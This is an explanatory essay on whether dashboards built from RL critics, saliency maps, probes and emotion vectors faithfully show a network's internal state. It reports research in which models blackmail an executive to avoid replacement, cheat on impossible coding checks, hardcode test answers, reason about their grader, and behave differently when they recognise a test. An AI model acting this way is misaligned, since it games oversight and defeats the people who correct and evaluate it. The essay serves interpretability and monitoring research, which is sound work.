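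A Q-learning agent estimates the value of each available action and, except when it is exploring, takes the one with the highest estimate. If its estimates are 2.1 for jumping and 2.4 for waiting, it waits, and an experimenter who raises the estimate for jumping to 2.5 will make it jump. The choice depends only on the differences between estimates, so adding 5 to all of them would change every reading without changing any action. A useful display would therefore show the estimates side by side.

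AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, chooses a move by simulating sequences of moves and estimating the value of the positions they lead to. It examines promising moves more often and usually plays the one it has examined most. A value dial would normally show the estimate for the current position, but the choice depends mostly on estimates for positions that haven't occurred yet. Overwriting the displayed number would therefore have little effect, though overwriting the estimates for positions after a sacrifice could change the move.

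### The coin and the wall

A critic can also learn to value something different from what its actor pursues. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they tested the agents with the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue the wrong goal.

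To find out what the critic had learned, they averaged its output over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A value gauge would have risen as the agent neared the wall, whether or not there was a coin.

The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic's estimate would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The reward was for the coin, the critic's estimate was highest beside the wall, and the actor moved right. In training, all three led to the same spot, so the value gauge would have looked like a reliable guide to what the agent was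 pursuing.

The researchers chose the descriptions "move right" and "reach the wall", and they accept that others might fit. The coin also had some effect on the actor, which missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. But the mismatch between actor and critic doesn't depend on which descriptions are used.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but an average-reward gauge might not show that anything needed fixing. If the coin is out of place in 1% of levels and the agent misses it every time, its average reward is still 9.9 out of 10. On the levels it fails, its regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it got, is the full 10.

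*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that an agent can misgeneralise even when training nearly maximises its average reward, but not when training nearly minimises its largest expected regret. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they didn't always find the policy that minimises this regret.

### Maps of what an agent attends to

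Saliency maps are also common displays for game-playing agents. They can show which parts of the screen affect the agent's choice of action or its estimate of future reward. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used such maps to make claims about agents, 46 claims in all. Forty of the claims were explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

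Atrey and colleagues found evidence against the popular explanation that agents playing Breakout learn to aim at tunnels. In the game, the player bounces a ball against a bank of bricks, and agents often open a tunnel through them. A saliency map highlights the area around the tunnel, so the researchers moved the bricks sideways to see whether the highlight would follow. It grew weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. The highlight depended heavily on the tunnel's position, which suggests that the agents hadn't learned to recognise tunnels in general.

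The maze game Amidar displays the agent's reward as a score on the screen, where the agent can see it. The saliency map often highlighted the score as strongly as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it repeatedly, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees, yet the highlight on the score remained much the same. The score evidently affected the agent's actions, but the brightness of the map didn't indicate how much. Some of the harm may have come from showing the agent scores unlike any it had seen in training, such as a falling score.

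Atrey and colleagues also tested the impression that saliency maps highlight enemies more strongly as they approach the player. For one enemy, the highlight tended to be stronger at close range, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency. When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was −0.028. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

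### Reading plans and values from trained networks

Researchers have since read more specific information from trained agents and changed that information to test their readings. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in which one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has no built-in search or model of its environment, unlike MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that plans by searching through a learned model.

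For each square on the board, the researchers trained probes to predict whether the agent would step there again, and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though an arrow was sometimes missing. Probes given only the board did far worse, which suggests that the agent's network had computed the routes. The predictions also improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before playing, as expected if it kept planning during those steps.

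Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans affected behaviour by building levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in the network's last layer, with random directions of similar size as a control.

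| Plan changed | Directions from trained probes | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 27.8% is an average over five sets of random directions, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so some sets must have worked far better than others, and a comparison with only one could have been badly misleading. Even so, changing an arrow changes what the agent does in the way the arrow indicates. The arrows therefore pass a test of both causal role and label validity that a PPO critic's dial would fail. The test levels were handmade, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan like this.

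In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for estimates of value, the chance that a partly written solution will end in a correct answer. They trained a probe to predict this chance from a language model's neurons, then discarded all but the most heavily weighted inputs. The probe could still predict it from fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer, which they called "value neurons".

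The value neurons scored 0.67 on average at predicting, before the model started to answer, whether it would solve a problem. The score is the chance that a problem the model solves gets a higher reading than one it fails, and guessing would score 0.5. The length of the question scored 0.62, so the early reading was only slightly better than question length as a predictor. By the end of the answer, the neurons mostly scored above 0.8.

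The neurons seem to matter to the model's performance. When the researchers set the top 1% to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Removing the same number of random neurons never lowered accuracy by more than 1.8 points. Removing the top 1% barely changed factual recall in the one layer where the researchers tested it.

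This result doesn't show that the model uses an estimate of its own success. Losing such an estimate shouldn't leave a model almost unable to do mathematics, so these neurons probably carry other information too. Factual recall may survive simply because its answers are shorter. A model that makes an answer-ruining error on one token in 200 would get through a five-token answer 98% of the time but a 300-token solution only 22% of the time. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. A better test of whether the neurons' name fits would be to raise and lower the estimate and check whether the model gives up sooner or takes more care.

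They also found neurons that predict the error δ for each paragraph of a solution, and named them "dopamine neurons" after the brain cells that signal similar errors. They trained and tested this probe only on paragraphs where the chance of success changed by more than about 0.3, so its accuracy on ordinary steps is less certain. Still, when the model wrote four candidates at each step and a program kept the one with the highest reading, average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. The reading affected the output here because the program used it to choose, whatever the neurons do inside the model.

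### Accurate readings of the wrong thing

A reward gauge can pass every test of its accuracy and still mislead people if the reward measures the wrong thing. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), introduce this problem with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" when an agent scores highly in a way its designer didn't intend.

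Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that sorts lists, and its reward is the number of tests passed out of 20. It finds the tests and writes a program that looks up the 20 expected answers. The reward gauge reads 20. If the agent has done this often, its critic will have learned to predict 20, so the value gauge also reads about 20 and the prediction error is close to zero. All three readings are accurate, even though the program can't sort a list that isn't in the tests.

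Goal misgeneralisation can lower a reward gauge, whereas reward hacking raises it. The CoinRun agent scored badly when the coin moved, so a reward gauge running during the test would have shown the failure. Detecting reward hacking requires a measurement that didn't contribute to the reward, such as a test on a new set of lists or a person reading the code.

### Does the agent seek reward?

Turner (2022) argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that those computations need not be about reward. If he is right, a reward gauge does not necessarily show how far the agent is getting what it wants.

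Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens habits such as grabbing rubbish when it comes into view. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press the button itself. Its existing motives concern rubbish, and pressing the button would only train it to press the button again. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", much as McDermott renamed UNDERSTAND, to show how much the view that the robot would seek reward rests on the word's pleasant associations.

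Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He accepts that some algorithms would produce one. In value iteration, a program passes the value of each reward back through all the states that lead to it, and the agent moves towards the highest value. It would travel to the far side of the world for a large enough reward. But the guarantee that it would do so assumes that it learns about every option, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods such as PPO, where the agent doesn't use value estimates when choosing actions.

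The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that training selects for whatever scores best. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than completing the task, so training should favour that policy. Steve Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, thought the outcome depends on what happens early in training. If task completion and reward coincide at first, the agent may come to want either or both, and an agent that wants the task done may then avoid experiences that would change that goal. He would soften Turner's claim to say that agents won't *necessarily* maximise reward. Lukas Finnveden objected that task completion and reward rarely coincide, because when people supply the ratings, a system can almost always score slightly better by working out what they will rate highly.

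The dispute also extends to other algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a later forum question, reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms and asks for proofs or experiments. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the measure of success that guides learning from the states an agent tries to reach when it acts. Only the second still operates after training stops, though both operate in agents that keep learning.

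The CoinRun results support Turner's point that an agent can learn something that was only correlated with reward. They provide little evidence about Christiano's point, because a small network that plays one game has no sophisticated understanding of how its trainers score it. Language models may have such an understanding, since they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed that case.

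OpenAI reported in 2026 that several leading models, at intermediate stages of training, had reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward, without any special prompting. OpenAI counts this reasoning as evidence of reward-seeking but a poor way to measure it, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking is broader than Turner's because it also covers models that seek the grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

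Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means. It adds that the same assumptions make several related goals plausible. For example, an AI might care about the return on a single action, whereas a reward-seeker cares about the whole episode. The two would behave alike in typical cases, and a reward gauge would give the same readings for both, although Redwood thinks the AI that cares about single actions might be less likely to try to take control from people.

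## Can a dashboard read a neural network's state from its activations?

Two systems that earn the same reward for different reasons may still differ inside, so a designer might connect the dial to the network's activations. These are unlabeled numbers, and to display "confidence" or "desperation", the designer first has to find a pattern in them that fits the label.

### The case for a dashboard

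Viégas and Wattenberg think chatbots should have instruments, just as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. Their argument rests on two conjectures: that neural networks contain interpretable models of the world they deal with, and that simplified readings from those models would help users.

To support the first conjecture, they cite a network that was trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. They accept that a language model could plausibly be a haphazard collection of statistics instead. A dashboard could still be useful if a network combined a few interpretable models with a mass of memorised statistics.

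They expect two of these models to matter in almost any system. The User Model is what the network represents about the person it is talking to, such as their age or nationality. The System Model is what it represents about itself, such as whether it is writing fiction or news. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, traces the idea to a question Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese about what to wear to a formal work event. The reply showed a guess about her gender that would rarely be visible in English. ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man, then switched to feminine forms when she suggested a dress.

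Viégas and Wattenberg would have a dashboard show even unreliable models. On a Tesla's screen, the surrounding cars sometimes jump between lanes at a stop light, which reminds the driver that the car's picture of the road is imperfect. They also think some accurate readings are better left out, since a programmer might not enjoy seeing a coding assistant's estimate of his skill. When they published the proposal in 2023, they had run no user studies and found no specific evidence of either model in a large system. In 2024, they and their colleagues built a dashboard for the User Model.

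### How a linear probe is trained

To train a probe, researchers collect texts with known labels, such as conversations with male and female users. They run the network on each text and save its activations at one layer. A linear probe then gives each activation a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂ + … + θₙ*x*ₙ), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

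The *x*'s are the activations and the θ's are the probe's weights. Training adjusts these weights until *p* is high for texts with the label and low for the others, while a penalty on large weights makes the probe less likely to fit quirks of the examples. The network doesn't change. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on texts they kept out of training.

Suppose a layer had only two activations and the probe's trained weights were 2 and −1. For activations of (0, 1), the weighted sum is −1 and the probe gives a probability of 27%. An experimenter can also use the weights as a direction for steering. Adding one unit along that direction changes the activations to about (0.89, 0.55) and raises the probe's reading to 77%.

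The probe's reading was bound to rise, because the experimenter added exactly what the probe measures to the activations. It would have risen even if no later layer used those activations. A steering experiment is informative only if the experimenter also measures what the network does next.

### TalkTuner

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, which displays a chatbot's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the conversation. Each attribute appears with its leading estimate and a confidence percentage. The user can pin an attribute, for example by setting gender to 100% male, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

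The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model with 5,120 activations per token at each layer. No suitable conversations with labelled users were available, so Chen and colleagues had language models generate 13,900 by role-playing users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The researchers then asked GPT-4 to guess the attribute from each conversation. Its guesses matched the assigned labels for 88% of the age conversations, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it couldn't judge education reliably.

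They trained two sets of probes on these conversations. For the reading probes, they added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" to the end of each conversation and read the activations at its last word. For the control probes, they used the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the network begins its answer.

To compare the two sets, they wrote 30 questions for each attribute whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the chatbot towards opposite values of the attribute, such as male and female, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its value. Guessing would be right half the time.

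| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading accuracy, reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Reading accuracy, control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Steering success, reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering success, control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The reading probes were slightly better at reading but clearly worse at steering, where they succeeded on about 105 of the 120 questions and the control probes on about 117. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steer better because they were trained on activations produced while the network was preparing for many different tasks. The reading probes were trained on activations from a network that had just been prompted to name the attribute. That prompt, an unfinished sentence, might even lead the network to infer the user's gender when it otherwise would not.

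A dashboard that uses each set of probes for what it does best therefore connects its "gender" dial to one direction and its "gender" control to another. This is reasonable engineering as long as the two usually agree. But steering the model successfully with the control probe does not show that what the dial measures affects the answer.

The steering revealed behaviour that users would want to know about. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot initially offered direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it towards treating the user as having low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights. One participant in the user study asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got eight days when he set his status to low.

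### Accurate about whom?

Nineteen people tried the dashboard while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, the displayed age, gender and education matched the participants' own descriptions 78% of the time on average. A dashboard that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all the participants had at least a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women.

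The figure also measures how well the dial matched participants' questionnaires, which is different from whether it faithfully showed the chatbot's internal state. If the chatbot has mistaken a man for a woman, a faithful dial should show "female". This happened to one man, who kept getting suggestions for dresses. The dial was wrong about his gender but apparently showed what the chatbot had inferred, a pattern Chen and colleagues saw several times. Comparing the dial with the chatbot's advice would be a better test of faithfulness.

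Participants tended to trust the chatbot more when the dashboard described them correctly. That is sensible if they want suitable advice, but their trust is little evidence of the display's quality. Averaged over all turns, the dashboard was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Some women lost trust in the chatbot after finding that it gave them more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

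Participants wanted to keep the dashboard and rated their wish to see the User Model at 6.11 out of 7 on average. The study was small, covered one chatbot and drew mainly on people from science and technology. Weaver reports that when Viégas and Wattenberg presented the prototype at a 2025 workshop, some attendees objected that certain probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. The invented conversations make this a serious worry, because a model asked to play a female user may write a stereotype of one. One of the workshop's proposals was to use real conversations.

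### Information that is present but unused

A probe can find information that the network never uses. For example, when a network solves an addition problem written in English, its activations may encode whether the spelling is British or American. A probe could detect this, although the spelling is irrelevant to the answer.

A probe can also learn a task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking for this by giving each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 7. The language model wasn't trained on these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. If a probe scores 95% at identifying parts of speech and 90% on the arbitrary labels, its selectivity, the difference between the scores, is only 5 points, and the 95% may be due more to the probe than to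 the network. Simple probes usually have less capacity to memorise, which is one reason to prefer linear ones.

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues described amnesic probing, a method designed to test whether the network uses that information. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property. They then compared the effect on the network's predictions with the effect of removing random directions. How easily a probe could read a property poorly predicted how much its removal mattered. As with other ablations, the network may still hold the same information in another form.

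A probe can also detect a real feature but give it the wrong label. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ranked the features in a version of the Llama language model by how strongly they responded to texts about particular emotions. The top feature for boredom promoted words such as "waiting" and "patience", the one for excitement promoted "festival" and "concert", and the one for confusion promoted "street" and "sidewalk". Each feature seemed to represent a scene where the emotion often occurs.

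Better test material can catch some of these mistakes. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) provides scenes that convey an emotion without emotional keywords, each paired with a neutral scene. The paper warns that the paired scenes can still differ in other ways. A scene written to inspire admiration is more engaging than the neutral one, so a probe that responds to it might be detecting interest rather than admiration.

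### Emotion vectors in Claude

The most detailed attempt to read emotions from a network's activations is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. The researchers chose 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had Claude write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in all. They told Claude not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey it through actions, thoughts and circumstances.

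The researchers ran the stories back through Claude and turned its activations into one vector for each emotion:

1. They averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion should have become apparent.
2. They averaged these results over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. This removes whatever the stories have in common.
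3. They ran Claude on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions along which its activations varied, taking enough of them to cover half of the variation. They removed those directions from each emotion vector.

A reading for "afraid" measures how much the activations at a given token point along the "afraid" vector. Most readings came from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

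The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and only the dose varied. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell, both measured just before Claude's answer. The vectors also form a pattern familiar from psychology. The direction along which they differ most correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and a second direction correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal.

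Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this pattern surprising, and expect a much simpler model of word meanings to show something similar. The pattern is evidence that the vectors encode the relations between emotion words, but it doesn't show whether they affect what Claude does.

### Preferences

The researchers wrote descriptions of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. They asked Claude to choose between the activities in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders, for a total of 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions. From the choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, a rating also used to rank chess players. They also recorded the emotion readings while Claude read about each activity. The Elo scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the "blissful" reading and −0.74 with the "hostile" reading.

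They then steered with an emotion vector while Claude read the descriptions of half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the Elo scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that gains 212 points would beat a previously equal one 77% of the time. Across the 35 vectors they tried, the effect of steering with a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with the correlation measured earlier between that vector's reading and Claude's preferences. So the vectors that predicted Claude's choices mostly also changed them in the same direction.

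This is much better evidence than decoding alone. But the researchers applied the vector to the words describing an activity, so "blissful" may have made the activity seem more pleasant without putting Claude in a general state of bliss. "How attractive this option looks" might be a more accurate label for a dial displaying this vector.

### Blackmail and cheating

The researchers got their best-known results by steering Claude during tests of bad behaviour. In one test, Claude plays a company's email assistant. It learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The tests used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version readily recognises the scenario as a test and so doesn't attempt blackmail.

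In another test, Claude has to write code that passes a set of checks that no honest solution can pass. One task asks for a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The lists in the checks all rise in regular steps, so Claude can cheat with a formula that works only for such lists.

The researchers measured steering strength as a fraction of the activations' average size. The table shows how often Claude misbehaved when they added or subtracted a vector at a strength of 0.05.

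| Test and vector | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, "desperate" | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail, "calm" | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Adding up a list, "desperate" | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Adding up a list, "calm" | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" at −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1. With "calm", it fell from about 65% to about 10% over the same range. The rise from 5% to 70% overstates how far desperation raises cheating above Claude's normal rate, because the 5% was measured at −0.1.

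Some vectors had effects that a simple meter would obscure. Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but adding more reduced it, because Claude then revealed the affair to the whole company and had nothing left to threaten with. Someone looking only at the blackmail rate would think that strong anger had made Claude safer. Subtracting the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, and Claude showed fewer moral reservations, so a low reading on a nervousness meter could be a warning.

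### Cheating without visible emotion

When the researchers subtracted the "calm" vector, Claude's text often showed the change, with capital letters, self-interruptions and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. But in the list-adding task, adding the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat with no clear sign of emotion in the text. Its reasoning was methodical. It identified the regular steps in the lists and wrote code that checked only ten points before applying the formula.

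An emotion meter that classifies a model's words would have shown nothing unusual in that steered run. A dial connected to the "desperate" vector would have registered the change, but partly just because the experimenters had added that vector themselves. A designer can learn more from runs without steering. In one of them, the "desperate" reading rose as Claude's solutions kept failing, jumped when Claude considered cheating, and fell once the cheat passed the checks.

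Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, warns that training a model not to express negative emotions may teach it to conceal them while the underlying representations continue to affect its behavior. A display based on the model's text would then become less faithful as the model expressed fewer negative emotions.

### Why a mood dial would misdescribe the vectors

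The emotion vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage and the words that come next, and that emotion may belong to anyone. They don't behave like a lasting mood, such as the sadness that someone who has had terrible news still feels while reading a cheerful sentence.

In the blackmail test, the "desperate" reading first jumped in response to the executive's desperation, when Claude read his email begging a colleague to keep his affair secret. The reading was high again later, when Claude was weighing its own options. In another conversation, the "calm" reading was close to zero during a user's frantic, excited message but rose when Claude began its measured reply.

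The readings depend heavily on where in the text they are taken. For eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from Claude's, the readings at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those at the last token before Claude's reply. The readings just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with those during the reply, compared with 0.59 for the readings at the end of the user's message.

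The researchers then searched for a lasting emotional state. They created dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions but might hide it, talk about a neutral topic, write a story or discuss other people. They trained a single probe to identify the character's emotion in all these conditions. Its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83%, depending on the condition, compared with 7% for guessing.

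When the researchers ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents, the readings were very low overall, and the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of the artificial dialogues. A designer who had seen only the earlier evidence might have built a mood dial from it. TalkTuner's probes, which also learned from artificial dialogues, should be tested on ordinary documents too.

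The search doesn't rule out a lasting emotional state in Claude, which might exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Alternatively, Claude might use attention to retrieve the relevant emotion from earlier text when needed. Sofroniew and colleagues think this retrieval could make an assistant's emotions look consistent without any persistent activity behind them.

A dial that averaged the readings over a conversation would look like it showed a mood, but only because averaging smooths the readings. It would also mix Claude's emotions with those of the user and of anyone they discussed. A dial could partly separate the speakers, because the researchers found one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another, nearly unrelated set for those of the other party. Neither set is specific to Claude, since both also work for dialogues between two invented people. The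 most defensible dial would take its reading just before each reply and be labeled "emotional tone of the coming reply".

### What the vectors respond to

The stories are an obvious source of error. Claude wrote them to order, so they may contain stereotyped emotions, and people in desperate stories tend to face deadlines, debts and locked doors. The "desperate" vector may represent the emotion, the kind of situation that produces it, or both. Steering can't easily separate these, since a model that represents itself as trapped might cheat as readily as one that represents itself as desperate. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) takes up this question with a test drawn from the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. (A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.)

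Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt the emotion vectors in Google's Gemma 2 27B. For each of 171 emotions, he found the token with the highest reading across 47,274 documents. For 90 of the emotions, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". In 148 cases, a top document contained the emotion's own name, but the highest reading fell on that word in only 9 of them.

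Some of this comes from looking at extremes. Random directions also peaked on such empty tokens, and did so more often than the emotion vectors (66.0% of the time, compared with 51.5%). Hollowell also found that the passages around the peaks generally fit the emotion. Every vector gave higher readings on its own stories than on ordinary text, by a median of about two standard deviations.

A display that colours individual words by emotion, as Anthropic's published examples do, therefore looks more precise than the vectors are. Colouring whole passages would be safer. Hollowell's results are also a reason to avoid too many dials. Among 16 vectors for kinds of fear, "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20 passages, and the group behaved like one detector of racing hearts. Separate dials for these two words would look independent but give nearly the same reading.

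### How strong is the steering?

A strength of 0.05 may be a substantial change. Each layer of Gemma 2 27B has 4,608 activations per token. If they pointed in a random direction, their component along any given vector would typically be 1/√4,608, or about 1.5%, of their total size. Adding 5% would be more than three times that. Real activations aren't random, so this is only a rough guide. The experiment on preferences used a strength of 0.5, ten times higher.

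Sofroniew and colleagues report readings taken without steering in standard deviations, but steering strength as a fraction of the activations' size. If they reported both in the same units, readers could see whether Claude's desperation reading ever gets as high without steering as it did with it. If it doesn't, steering may have put the network into a state that it never reaches in normal use, which is a general weakness of interventions.

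Two findings make it less likely that the effects are an artefact of steering too strongly. First, steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so steering in just any direction doesn't cause it. Second, the researchers ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each without steering, and the versions with higher "desperate" readings tended to produce more blackmail. But six prompts is a small sample, and something else about a prompt could raise both the reading and the rate of blackmail.

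Anthropic built the model, designed the tests and judged the results, which is another reason for caution. It published the method in detail, including the prompts and the list of emotions, but not the code or the stories. People outside the company can't read or steer Claude's activations, so they can repeat the work only on other models.

### Replications in open models

Hollowell copied the method closely, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. He tested a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller assistant models and only nine stories per emotion. The table compares how well the two main directions among the vectors match human ratings. For the smaller models, it gives the best result across all layers and both sets of stories.

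| Study | Model | Correlation with pleasantness | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Pleasantness replicates well, although picking the best of 30 or 40 layers flatters the smaller models. Hollowell chose his layer in advance.

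The evidence for arousal is weaker. In the smaller models, the arousal correlation never exceeded 0.21 with stories from Apertus but passed 0.40 with stories from Gemma. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because it appeared as a separate direction only with all 171 emotions and in the later layers. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. A designer of an arousal dial would have to report which stories and emotions they used.

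A dial designed for one layer may give meaningless readings at another. In Gemma-4-E4B, with stories from Apertus, the match with pleasantness peaked at layer 16 and had almost vanished by layer 18. In Apertus-8B, it was close to zero through the first half of the network and then rose sharply. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the direction for pleasantness changed from layer to layer, even where the overall arrangement of the emotions stayed much the same.

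Hollowell found that the correlation with pleasantness was already 0.48 at the layer where words enter the network, before the network had processed any context. Much of the pattern evidently comes from the meanings of individual words, so finding it in a new model is weak evidence that the model has emotional states of its own.

Neither replication involved steering. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) did steer, and emotion vectors changed the behaviour of open models at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. As side effects, one family of models began to produce Chinese words and another began to produce emoji. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B, another open model, along directions for valence, arousal and dominance, and reported effects on its reasoning,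 safety and behaviour as an agent. As with anger in Claude, increasing an emotion didn't always increase its effect.

Together, these experiments make it likely that emotion directions exist in many language models and can influence them. The link between desperation and cheating has less support, because the evidence comes from one developer's tests of its own model. A model with 124 million parameters is far too weak to attempt the coding tasks, so it can't be used to test that link.

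### Using the readings as an alarm

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring the vectors while a model is in use and checking its output more closely when the "desperate" or "angry" reading is high. This could be useful even if the "desperate" vector represented a type of situation, such as being trapped, because the situation may predict cheating just as well as the emotion does. But the desperation of other people, such as the executive in the emails, should not trigger the alarm, and neither should harmless strain. In an ordinary coding session, the "desperate" reading rose when Claude noticed how much of its token budget it had used.

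Steering results can't show how well an alarm would work. Suppose a model cheats in one session out of 200, and the alarm sounds in 80% of those sessions and in 5% of the honest ones. In 10,000 sessions, it would sound in 40 of the 50 with cheating and in about 500 honest ones, so only about 7% of its warnings would be right. A developer who relies on such a probe should report both rates, measured on ordinary sessions without steering. Alarms set off by harmless strain in a long coding session would count as false.

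## Does forcing the computation through named variables make the display faithful?

Researchers add probes after training a network, so the network may not use what a probe finds. They can instead build the displayed variables into the network, so that its answer can depend only on those variables' values. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks.

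### Two functions and three ways to train them

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, *g*, turns an input *x* into a list of values for named concepts. The second, *f*, turns those values into an answer and receives nothing else:

ĉ = *g*(*x*), ŷ = *f*(ĉ)

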